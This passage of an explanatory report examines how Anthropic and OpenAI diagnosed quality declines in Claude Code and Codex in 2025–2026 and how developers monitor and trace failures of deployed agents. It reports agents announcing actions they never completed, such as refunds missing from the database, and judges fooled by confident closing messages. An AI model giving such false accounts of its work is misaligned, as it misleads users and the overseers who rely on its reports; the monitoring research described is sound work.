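To check the hardware, the team trained models to predict hourly user retention from features of the requests, such as the hardware, the server cluster, the Codex version, the time of day and the customer's plan. If users whose requests run on one kind of hardware leave more often, that hardware may be giving them worse results. Many other things affect retention, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the direct evaluations supported the same conclusion.

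Compaction happens when a session has nearly filled the context window. The harness has the model summarise the conversation, clears the window and starts again from the summary. After a second compaction, the agent may be working from a summary of a summary, without the details that either one left out. A growing share of sessions used compaction. Tibo and the team changed it to avoid nested summaries and added a warning that long conversations can make the model less accurate.

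Constrained sampling limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output fits a required format. A bug in it made the model produce token sequences unlike those in its training data, and some answers changed language mid-sentence. OpenAI's team also found that Codex sometimes deleted and recreated a file after a failed edit. Both faults belong with OpenAI's other redesign cases, covered in a later section.

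The team found no single large cause. It attributed the complaints to these smaller faults and to gradual shifts in behaviour, some encouraged by new features such as compaction. Users had also connected more MCP tools over time, and simpler set-ups did better in OpenAI's evaluations. Part of the decline therefore probably came from gradual changes in how people used Codex, which OpenAI could not fix by rolling back a release.

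This conclusion deserves less confidence than the individual repairs. A week's search can miss a cause, and the October evaluations might have missed the same problems as the September ones, which had shown nothing wrong. Because the team changed the hardware, the flags and the compaction at almost the same time, it would also be hard to tell which change helped if complaints subsided. OpenAI turned the temporary effort into a permanent team that studies how Codex performs in real use.

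### Anthropic, March to April 2026

Anthropic began investigating a new wave of complaints in early March 2026. Its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces them to three changes in the harness. The changes affected Claude Code, the office agent Claude Cowork and the kit other developers use to build agents on the same harness. They did not affect the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model.

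| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Brevity instruction | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

At least one of the three problems was active on 41 of the 47 days between 4 March and 20 April, and two overlapped for 12 days. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced them at first.

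Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers or acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and announced the change inside Claude Code. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a selector to make the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the old default.

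**The discarded reasoning.** Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so it can later see why it made an edit. To avoid processing the whole conversation again at every message, Anthropic keeps the processed text in a cache, which it deletes after a period of inactivity. The first message after a long break therefore requires processing the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case, given by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user who returned to a 900,000-token session after an hour could use a significant part of a usage limit on one message.

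Anthropic's remedy was to delete old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning. Suppose Claude decided not to rename a function because another program depended on it, and the user then took a lunch break of over an hour. After the break, Claude could still see its edits but not why it had kept the function's name, so it might rename it. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step disappeared. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users' limits ran out unusually fast.

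This change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by employees. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

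Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), an independent developer, disagreed in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Willison had 11 open sessions that had been idle for an hour or more, and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones. If many people work like this, the tests missed an ordinary way of using the product.

**The brevity instruction.** Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write at length. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran ablations, removing lines from the prompt one by one and measuring the effect, with a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus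 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line. It did not name the evaluation or say how large it was. A later section discusses how many runs it takes to establish a 3% drop.

Anthropic then changed its process so that more employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and any change that might make the agent less capable would get a trial period and a gradual rollout. Engineers also reran their automated code reviewer on the changes that had caused the trouble. It found the caching bug with Opus 4.7 and access to all the relevant code repositories, but not with Opus 4.6. This result is encouraging, but testing the reviewer on changes already known to be faulty doesn't measure how many false alarms it would raise on sound ones.

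The company has since come to rely more on such reviewers. By October 2026, Claude was writing roughly 90% of Claude Code's own code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic stated that nobody on the team keeps a complete mental model of the code, and one proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. The caching bug arose where three systems met, and a reviewer without an overall picture can easily miss that sort of fault.

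### Users' criticism

Most of the anger in 2026 concerned how Anthropic treated the complaints. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company later described some of the changes as improvements users had asked for. On 14 April, nine days before the postmortem, Fortune (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying in its defence that the lower effort setting had appeared in the changelog, the public list of updates. That was a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but it did not tell users that, until 10 April, a caching bug had also been damaging their sessions.

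Several users said that the company had "gaslit" them. In LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, praised the postmortem's detail but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. He argued that developers most need information during an incident, including word that the company is investigating, even if it doesn't yet know the cause. Kris Kang, a head of product at the software company JetBrains, said that without notice of a change, developers can't tell whether their own code, their prompt, the model or the tool is at fault.

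Some users supported their complaints with data. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from reading files before acting towards editing them straight away, and concluded that it "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering". InfoQ noted that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's three causes, although the postmortem did not confirm every claim. Laurenzo's method requires only traces and can be used without test tasks. But the sessions came from real work, which may have become harder or easier over those weeks.

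Other figures from the time are less useful. Dave Kennedy, the head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%, because it combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, while Anthropic's measured the effect of one line in a prompt on one evaluation. Nolan also cites the security company Veracode, which found vulnerabilities in 52% of coding tasks with Opus 4.7, 51% with Opus 4.1 and 50% with Sonnet 4.5. These results are nearly equal and compare different models, so they are not evidence of a decline in March.

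Users also questioned Anthropic's motives. Demand had strained its servers, as the company told Nolan, and lower effort and shorter conversations both save computing power. One commenter on the forum Hacker News suspected that "latency" was a convenient excuse for cutting costs. The postmortem mentions cost, but as the user's cost of resuming a session. The same change can shorten the wait, spare the user's limit and save the company money, so readers can't tell from the technical account which aim was the main one.

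### Who noticed, and what the tests had missed

In all three cases, outsiders reported the problem before the companies' own measurements detected it. The brevity instruction is a partial exception, since Anthropic's engineers identified it through ablations within four days, but they ran those ablations only because users had already forced an investigation.

None of the three accounts attributes the problems to a change in the model itself. Anthropic's 2025 bugs were in the servers, its 2026 bugs were in the harness, and OpenAI found small faults in several layers. A customer testing Claude through the API in March 2026 would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in Claude Code.

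Of the three changes Anthropic made in 2026, the one to the effort setting had shown slightly worse results in internal evaluations, and Anthropic accepted them in exchange for speed. InfoQ wrote that the evaluations had failed to catch any of the three changes, which is too harsh for this one. Anthropic misjudged what its customers wanted, so this was a failure of validation rather than verification. More test tasks would not have helped, but asking users or trying the change on a small group first might have.

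The other faults got through because the tests differed from real use. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations were too noisy and apparently didn't use the production route. In 2026, the tests didn't include sessions that had been left idle, employees used different versions from customers, and the first set of evaluations was too narrow to reveal the harm done by the line asking for brevity. OpenAI had moved all its employees to the customers' set-up in October 2025. Six months later, Anthropic promised a step in this direction, but only for "a larger share" of its staff.

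Anthropic's 2025 repairs focused on its servers and did not prevent the 2026 incidents, which had other causes. In 2026 the company could immediately rule out the servers, perhaps because of the earlier work, though Anthropic doesn't make that connection.

Companies fix faults that produce error messages much faster. On 2 June 2026, Codex wrongly rejected requests during an outage that, according to OpenAI, lasted about two and a quarter hours. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records that the company announced elevated errors on its newest model at 10:34 on 27 November and a fix at 10:40. An automatic alarm can count rejected requests, but no such count exists for answers that arrive normally and are a little worse. Companies have to rely on user reports instead, and these are hard to use. One user who complained on OpenAI's forum, in *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*,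 admitted to having no solid evidence. Another thread, *Codex is rapidly degrading*, mixes complaints about poor results with complaints that the program hangs, a problem that may have a quite different cause.

### Cases since April 2026

Neither company seems to have published a similarly thorough investigation since then, though complaints have continued. According to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI's head of Codex admitted on 15 May that two bugs had made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for two days, and announced the next day that both were fixed. If that is accurate, OpenAI responded much faster than in 2025, but outsiders can learn little from such a short notice.

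In June, the user vguptaa45 went further. In *GPT-5.5 Codex reasoning-token clustering*, vguptaa45 examined Codex's local records and found that GPT-5.5 stopped reasoning after exactly 516 tokens disproportionately often. A blog post, *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026), reports that the data covered 390,195 responses, with 3,363 such stops across all models. It also describes a small replication in which another user gave the model one hard problem ten times. Four runs stopped at exactly 516 tokens and gave wrong answers, while the other six used 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and gave correct ones. If reasoning length were unrelated to correctness, the probability of the four wrong answers falling on exactly those four runs would be 1 in 210.

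The replication covers a single problem and can't show why the model stopped. Some users suspected that OpenAI's system assigns tasks to fixed budgets and gives too little to those it classifies as easy. The original reporter made no such claim, and OpenAI had offered no official explanation by 9 July. Still, a spike at one exact number is a far clearer signal than a general impression that answers have got worse, and any Codex user can look for it in their own logs.

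### What a company's own account can establish

Only the company can see most of the evidence, including the dates of internal changes, the server that handled a request, and the tests that a change passed. This makes the accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI valuable. They also include details that a purely defensive document would omit, such as the deleted workaround and the ignored jump in complaints. The accounts are strongest at explaining what went wrong. When engineers can switch a fault on and off, as they could with the brevity line, they have good evidence that it caused a measured loss.

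They are much weaker on completeness. In April 2026, Boris Cherny, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, reported on five sessions a user had submitted. All had run at high effort, so the lower default couldn't explain their errors. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a list of software packages, it had not reasoned at all. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking, a feature that lets the model decide at each turn how much to reason, and said the team was investigating. The postmortem doesn't mention this feature, so readers can't tell whether the investigation ruled it out or left the problem unresolved.

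InfoQ also collected two reports from users. In one, Claude Code passed work to the cheaper model Haiku more often than users expected, which they could see only in a detailed log. In the other, a user found the brevity wording still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced its removal, and got better results with a script that counteracted it. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script countered five kinds of failure at once, so its success doesn't show that the brevity limit was the cause.

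The size of the harm is also uncertain. In 2025, Anthropic published the share of requests and users that the routing error affected. It gave no comparable figures for 2026, so outsiders can't work out how many sessions lost their reasoning or how much faulty code resulted. No one can estimate from three accounts how often such declines occur. The companies wrote these accounts after loud public complaints, and they would not have written a postmortem for a decline that nobody noticed.

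A company's statements about its intentions are the hardest to check. In 2025, Anthropic stated that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, argues that a seller can lower the quality of a hosted model through a setting that the buyer can't read, without any broken part or bad intent. The change of default effort was similar, except that Anthropic had announced it and users could reverse it. According to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026), Anthropic admitted in November that it had hidden research limits on its model Fable 5 in June, but denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. The hidden limits came after the April postmortem and don't refute its technical findings, but they give customers a reason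 to run a fixed set of their own tasks regularly, since the supplier may not tell them when something has changed.

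## How do developers find out that a deployed agent is failing?

Developers learn about failures from six main sources: fixed rules that check outputs and tool calls, LLM judges that read traces, users' reports, users' behaviour, business metrics, and test tasks run on the live system. They need several sources because many agent failures produce no error message.

### Silent failures

*FailureAtlas* (2026) calls failures like the lamp refund "silent". The server returns HTTP 200, the code for a successful request, and passes every health check, but the result is wrong. Nobody opens an incident, so silent failures rarely appear in postmortems or reliability statistics.

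Some failures begin in a tool that returns wrong data without reporting an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, which was up to 691 times too large. Agents seldom notice such errors. In *SilentProbe* (Li and Guo, 2026), twelve models calling live services detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases, they told the user that something did not exist when it did.

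An agent can also report completing an action that it never completed. Advani (2026) calls this false success in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In simulated airline and retail service, 45% to 48% of failed runs ended this way, for example with a message reporting a refund that was not in the database. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 similar silent failures by coding agents in 1,030 traces from security-focused programming tasks.

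*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in one live system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 unit tests. The incidents went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, an error page ended up among the assistant's stored notes, and the model turned it into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that had never happened. A person reading the output noticed about 70% of the failures. That share doesn't measure how well the tests worked overall, because Wu left out the failures they caught, and failures that nobody has noticed yet are also missing.

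### Six sources of warning

The delays in this table are rough estimates for the refund agent.

| Source | Catches | Misses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Violations that someone foresaw | New kinds of failure | Under a second |
| LLM judges | Bad explanations, ignored instructions | Failures that look like successes, runs outside the sample | Seconds per trace, days for a rare fault |
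| User reports | Failures that annoy customers | Errors that customers overlook or profit from | Hours to weeks |
| User behaviour | Frustration that customers don't report | Wrong answers that customers accept | Minutes to days |
| Business figures | Accumulated losses, whatever their cause | Small losses, and the cause | Days to months |
| Scheduled test tasks | Changes in the model, servers or tools | Requests unlike the tests, intermittent faults | The interval between tests |

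A fixed rule is code that checks an output or tool call against a condition. The shop could block any refund above €100 and raise an alarm when the agent announces a refund for which no payment exists. Rules can also compare a tool's answers with each other. Suppose an agent asks the orders database how many delivered orders were sale items. The harness built by Dip and colleagues would send two further queries and check that

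$$N(\text{delivered, sale}) + N(\text{delivered, not sale}) = N(\text{delivered}).$$

If 40 of 300 delivered orders were sale items, a working database returns 40 for sale items, 260 for the rest and 300 for all orders. A database that ignores the sale filter returns 300 each time, so the first two counts no longer add up to the third. The check works without a known correct answer, but it at least triples the number of queries. It would also have missed the lamp refund, because the `date` field was consistently wrong.

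Rules are much better at catching a repeat than a first occurrence. When Wu reviewed 15 incidents, none could have been fully caught by the rules already in place, but the rules added afterwards covered at least half of the problem in 13 of them. Rules can also stop working unnoticed. For months, 67 of Wu's checks ran no code but reported success every time. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each new rule raises an alarm. IBM's AgentFixer comes with fifteen ready-made detectors, which a later section covers.

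LLM judges can assess things a simple rule can't, such as whether the agent explained a refusal correctly. Advani measured about four seconds per judgment, so judging every trace takes a lot of time. AWS's *Testing, evaluation, and validation frameworks* recommends continuously scoring a sample of live interactions and automatically rolling back a release when scores cross a threshold. Sampling delays the discovery of rare faults. If a judge scores 1% of traces, a fault that affects 30 runs a day will appear in the sample about once every three days.

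Judges are also weak at spotting false success, because a confident closing message makes them more likely to rate a run as successful. Advani compared five judge models, none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a simple classifier that counts words and phrases. The best judge had a 0.64 probability of ranking a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, compared with about 0.83 for the classifier and 0.5 for guessing. Advani also reports that the classifier found 72% of false successes, and the judge only 13%, when each flagged a tenth of the runs. This second comparison is unfair to the judge, because the published figures imply that nearly half of its test runs were false successes. Even a perfect judge could therefore have found only about a fifth of them by flagging a tenth of the runs. However, the classifier needs labelled examples from the business it monitors.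 One trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa.

User reports revealed the declines in Claude Code and Codex, but most users who encounter a failure never report it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations with a failure, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Many of these users had sent only one message, and the share was 50% among longer conversations. Newer models failed less often when given the same opening requests. Their failures were still mostly invisible, but this was close to inevitable because no user saw the new answers.

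Some people don't know that they can complain. *Feedback by Design* (2026) interviewed 16 users of chat agents and found that the inexperienced ones often just left, and that several of them didn't know a feedback function existed. Others have no reason to complain, such as the customer with the lamp, who had received €84.

Behaviour can reveal some of this unreported frustration. *TRACE* (2026) lists signs such as a thumbs-down, an abandoned session, a rephrased question and an abrupt change of topic. Each sign $s$ has a weight $w_s$ between 0.5 and 1, and the system multiplies it by its confidence that the sign is present. The session's score is the largest product:

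$$c = \max_s \left(w_s \cdot \text{conf}_s\right).$$

A session goes on to diagnosis if $c \geq 0.7$ or if it contains an explicit sign, such as a thumbs-down. A rephrased question with weight 0.8 and confidence 0.9 scores 0.72, so it passes. A sign with weight 0.5 can't reach the threshold, and neither can five such signs in one conversation, because the formula takes the maximum. *TRACE* treats abandonment as an explicit sign, but it is ambiguous, since a customer who got a good answer may close the window abruptly too.

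Business figures don't depend on what the agent or the customer believes. They revealed the shop's late refunds, but only 12 days after the `date` field had changed. Other businesses wait longer. The insurance agents in Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), *Measuring Agents in Production*, got feedback only through delayed consequences such as financial losses. Figures also reveal little about causes. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) notes that monitoring may record falling use of an agent without identifying the kind of failure behind it.

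Scheduled test tasks are requests with known answers that a team sends to the live system, say every hour. If the shop had been running its lamp test this way, on an order whose record it edited regularly, it would have found the changed field within an hour. Faults that affect only some runs are harder to find. Anthropic's routing error initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, 24 hourly tests have only an 18% chance of hitting the fault, and it takes 373 tests to reach a 95% chance. The tests must also take the same route as customers' requests, which is awkward for an agent that pays out real money.

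### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the refund agent now handles 100,000 runs a day, and 0.5% of them fail. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the good runs.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 500 | 450 |
| Good | 99,500 | 4,975 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,425 |

Only 450 of 5,425 alarms, about 8%, are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of runs fail, and the detector flags a share $r$ of the failures and a share $f$ of the good runs, then

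$$\Pr(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}.$$

A detector that caught every failure would raise the share of real alarms to only 9%. Lowering the false flag rate $f$ would help far more, but it would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half of the alarms to be real.

A detector's published precision therefore doesn't apply to a system with a lower failure rate. About 7% of the runs in Advani's test were false successes, and when the classifier flagged a tenth of all runs, half of its alarms were real. At the shop's failure rate, about 6% of its alarms would be real. When Dip and colleagues gave a judge the results of their consistency check, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. In the shop, about 3% of the judge's alarms would be real.

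A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a slower judge reviews only the 5,425 flagged runs, confirming 90% of the real failures and wrongly confirming 5% of the rest, 405 real alarms and 249 false ones remain, so 62% are real. At four seconds per run, the judge needs about 6 hours of computing time a day, compared with 111 hours for all the runs. However, the two stages together catch 81% of failures, down from 90% with the first check alone.

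This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If a cheerful closing message causes both to miss a failure, the second adds little. When Advani combined the classifier with a judge, the ranking score rose only from 0.834 to 0.855. A second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as the courier's delivery record.

Grouping means sorting alarms by a shared feature, such as the tool, the version or the type of order. The 4,975 daily false alarms would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 69, so a new fault that adds 50 alarms would not stand out in the total. But if alarms about recently edited orders normally number ten a day, a jump to 60 is obvious. An engineer can then open three or four traces from that group instead of thousands.

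Severity levels determine which alarms a person sees first, though they don't make the alarms more accurate. The shop might wake an engineer for an unauthorised payment, open a ticket for a wrongly refused refund, and only count clumsy replies. The routing needs testing too. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's system, a quiet-hours filter silenced even the emergency channel, and two other alarms failed for separate reasons.

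### How teams monitor agents in practice

The most detailed survey is by Pan and colleagues, who collected 306 responses between July and October 2025 and analysed the 86 that concerned agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of these answered the question about evaluation methods, which let respondents name several. Of those 31, 74% used human review, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules. With so few answers, the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points. That margin does not account for possible bias from recruiting many respondents through the researchers' own networks.

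Pan and colleagues also interviewed 20 teams, and every team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. In two of these teams, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, experts read the low-scoring answers, and the team checked a random sample of the rest. Only the random sample can reveal what the judge misses, but it has to be large. In the two-stage example above, the more than 99,000 unflagged runs each day include 95 failures, so reading 200 of those runs at random each day would find one failure about every five days.

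Many teams evidently record what their agents do without evaluating whether it was right. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* surveyed 1,340 people in November and December 2025. Among those with agents in production, 94% had some form of monitoring and 71.5% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, but only 44.8% evaluated live runs and 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells monitoring tools, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology, so other industries may well monitor and evaluate less.

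*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products. Of these, 17 had low confidence that model updates improved their product, 19 left testing to developers as a side task, and 7 had no explicit evaluation criteria.

### What a trace must record

An alarm is of little use if engineers can't reconstruct the run behind it. The lamp refund illustrates what they need.

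| Record | Use in the lamp case |
|---|---|
| Dated model version and settings | Rules out a model update |
| Versions of the system prompt and harness | Rules out a change by the shop's own team |
| Tool definitions and versions | Narrows the search to the data behind `get_order` |
| Everything the model received, including documents and memory | Confirms that the policy text was current |
| Full tool results | Preserves the wrong date, 12 May |
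| Numbers of the order, payment and conversation | Connects the accountant's list to the traces |

Langfuse (2024), which makes tracing software, also recommends attaching user feedback and evaluation scores to the trace, so that developers can go straight from a complaint to the run. When several agents share a task, their log entries need a common identifier. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a planning agent breaks down a refund request and a policy agent then takes over. Both agents' entries carry the identifier `refund_78421`, so an engineer can put them together.

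Logs can omit the detail that explains a failure. One of Wu's daily jobs failed for two days with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because the free quota at a backup model provider had run out. The provider's reply included this cause, but three layers of software each shortened the message. In the 60-day incident, the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools from reading a disk, and the logs recorded their empty output as normal. Logs therefore need to record a blocked check differently from a check that found nothing.

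### A common format for traces

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with its duration and a set of named attributes. The lamp refund would have one span for the whole run and, inside it, one for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names each model call's span after the operation and the requested model. A model name such as `deepseek-chat` can point to different versions over time, so developers still have to record the dated version separately.

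*OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) argues that a shared format lets companies change monitoring suppliers without rewriting their logging code, and reuse their existing sampling and redaction rules. Suppliers are adopting the format. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic began a public test of exporting traces from its platform in this format.

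The conventions for AI systems are still unstable. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the attribute that identifies the model's provider. After an upgrade, a dashboard that searches for the old name would find nothing, and an alarm based on that search would not go off. To limit such breakage, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says existing tools should keep using their current version of the conventions by default and let developers opt in to the newest. The project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) notes that it had no official release by 21 August.

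Adding the format to a new agent framework also takes substantial engineering time. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents write the code, a program checks the resulting traces against the conventions, and engineers review the work. The program checks only the format, so a trace of the lamp refund could meet every convention and still contain the wrong date.

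### Privacy

The log entries that engineers need most, such as customers' messages and tool results, often contain personal data. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 69% of deployed agents retrieved confidential data. The teams they interviewed relied on contracts that forbid model providers to train on this data, but such contracts don't limit what a company's own staff can read. Strict limits on access can also slow debugging, as Anthropic's privacy controls did in 2025 when it was searching for bugs in its servers.

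OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording message content optional. The course page *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* also mentions a recommendation to store the content elsewhere and put only a reference in the trace, so that a company can restrict access to the content. If the shop recorded no content, its engineers would see that `get_order` had succeeded, but not which date it had returned. As a compromise, software could redact the lamp customer's name and address but keep the dates and the fact that someone had edited the record, which is all the diagnosis required.

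To reduce how much their analysts read, companies could also show them only tags that describe each conversation. Potts and Sudhof had models tag conversations with signs such as "user expresses frustration", then had a model classify the failure from the tags alone. Two models agreed on 94% of cases when they used the tags, compared with 86% when they used the full text, although two models that agree can both be wrong. A model also still has to process the whole conversation to tag it.

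A team also has to decide how long to keep traces. Deleting them after 30 days limits the damage from a leak, but Wu's longest incident lasted 60 days, and by then the team would have no traces from before the fault to compare with. It could keep version numbers and the results of its rules for longer, since these need not contain anything a customer wrote.

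## How is the cause of a failure found?

An alarm or a complaint leads engineers to a failed run, and the trace shows where the failure became visible. It often began earlier, because an agent bases each step on the ones before it. Suppose the shop's agent handles this request:

| Step | Entry | Correct, given the steps before it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for a refund on a blue rug, order 5120 | – |
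| 2 | Model calls `get_order` | Yes |
| 3 | Tool returns two items delivered eight days ago: a grey rug (€90, full price) and a blue rug (€60, sale item) | Yes |
| 4 | Model notes that the rug cost €90 and was not a sale item | No |
| 5 | Model calls `get_policy` and receives the current text | Yes |
| 6 | Model concludes that the policy allows a refund | Yes |
| 7 | Model calls `issue_refund` for €90, and the payment succeeds | Yes |
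| 8 | Model confirms the refund to the customer | Yes |

The shop loses the money at step 7, but the agent goes wrong at step 4, when it reads the row for the grey rug. Every later step follows correctly from that mistake. An engineer who looked only at the payment might lower the €100 limit, but the agent could still misread the next order with two rugs.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent overlooked that film and put the one below it in the top ten instead. At step 19, the team answered that the rankings shared five films, when the correct number was six.

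### What counts as the cause

Much of the research on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ replaced by a correct action. A mistake is decisive if correcting it turns the failure into a success, and the cause is the earliest decisive mistake:

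$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\}.$$

If the agent had read the right row at step 4, it would have seen a sale item and refused. Declining to pay at step 7 would also have saved the money, but step 4 is earlier.

The definition leaves the steps before $t$ unchanged and assumes that the steps after it are correct. Taken literally, it would also pick out an early mistake that the agent had already repaired. Human annotators have to use judgment to exclude such mistakes, which are common. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found 381 errors in 50 failed runs, about 7.6 per run, and only one error in each run was critical. Of the others, the agents later repaired 62%, 31% persisted to the end, and 7% did no harm because nothing later depended on them.

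Some failures contain no harmful action. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) looked for a point of no return, the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found one in only 66 of 596 failed customer-service runs (11%). In the other runs, the agent stopped or handed the task to a person while the goal was still within reach. An engineer who looks for a harmful step in every failure will therefore often blame a harmless one. These agents succeeded in only 64 of 660 runs, however, so stronger ones may fail in other ways.

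The first mistake may not be the best thing to repair, even when it is correctly identified. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents in a team may receive a correction or new evidence and still keep their wrong answer. It is hardly possible to prevent every first mistake, so their failure to change the answer may matter more.

### Reading and sorting traces

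Finding the cause of a failure requires traces of what the agent did. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent sends several subagents to search in parallel. Users reported that the agents were "not finding obvious information", and the team couldn't see why. The agents might have written bad queries, chosen poor sources or run into tool failures. These problems need different fixes, but the user sees the same incomplete answer in each case.

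After adding tracing to the live system, the team could diagnose the failures and fix them systematically. It monitored the agents' decision patterns and interactions, but not the contents of individual conversations. Ge and colleagues treat the case as evidence that developers need to plan for diagnosis when they design an agent. Anthropic does not report how often each cause occurred, so its account supports the value of tracing but does not show how much it helped.

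Since one trace may be untypical, teams read a sample of failed runs and code them. A reader writes a short note on what went wrong in each run, groups similar notes into types, and defines each type clearly enough for someone else to apply it. A second reader then labels the same runs independently. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

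where $p_o$ is the share of labels on which they agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. If two readers agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, $\kappa$ is 0.88.

Cemri and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to build MAST, a widely cited list of failure types for teams of agents. Six annotators read 200 traces from seven open-source systems, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and derived the types from the traces instead of starting with a fixed list. They arrived at 14 types in three groups:

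- **Design of the system**, such as an agent that repeats steps or loses the conversation history.
- **Coordination between agents**, such as a conversation that restarts without reason.
- **Verification**, such as a run that ends before anyone has properly checked the result.

Three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, though the sample was small. The list also doesn't fit every system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined teams whose agents work for different parties and keep their own private records. Three MAST types, including repeated steps and lost history, had no counterpart in these teams because they are defined for agents that share one process. The shop has a single agent, so it would have little use for the coordination group and would need its own types, such as "misread order".

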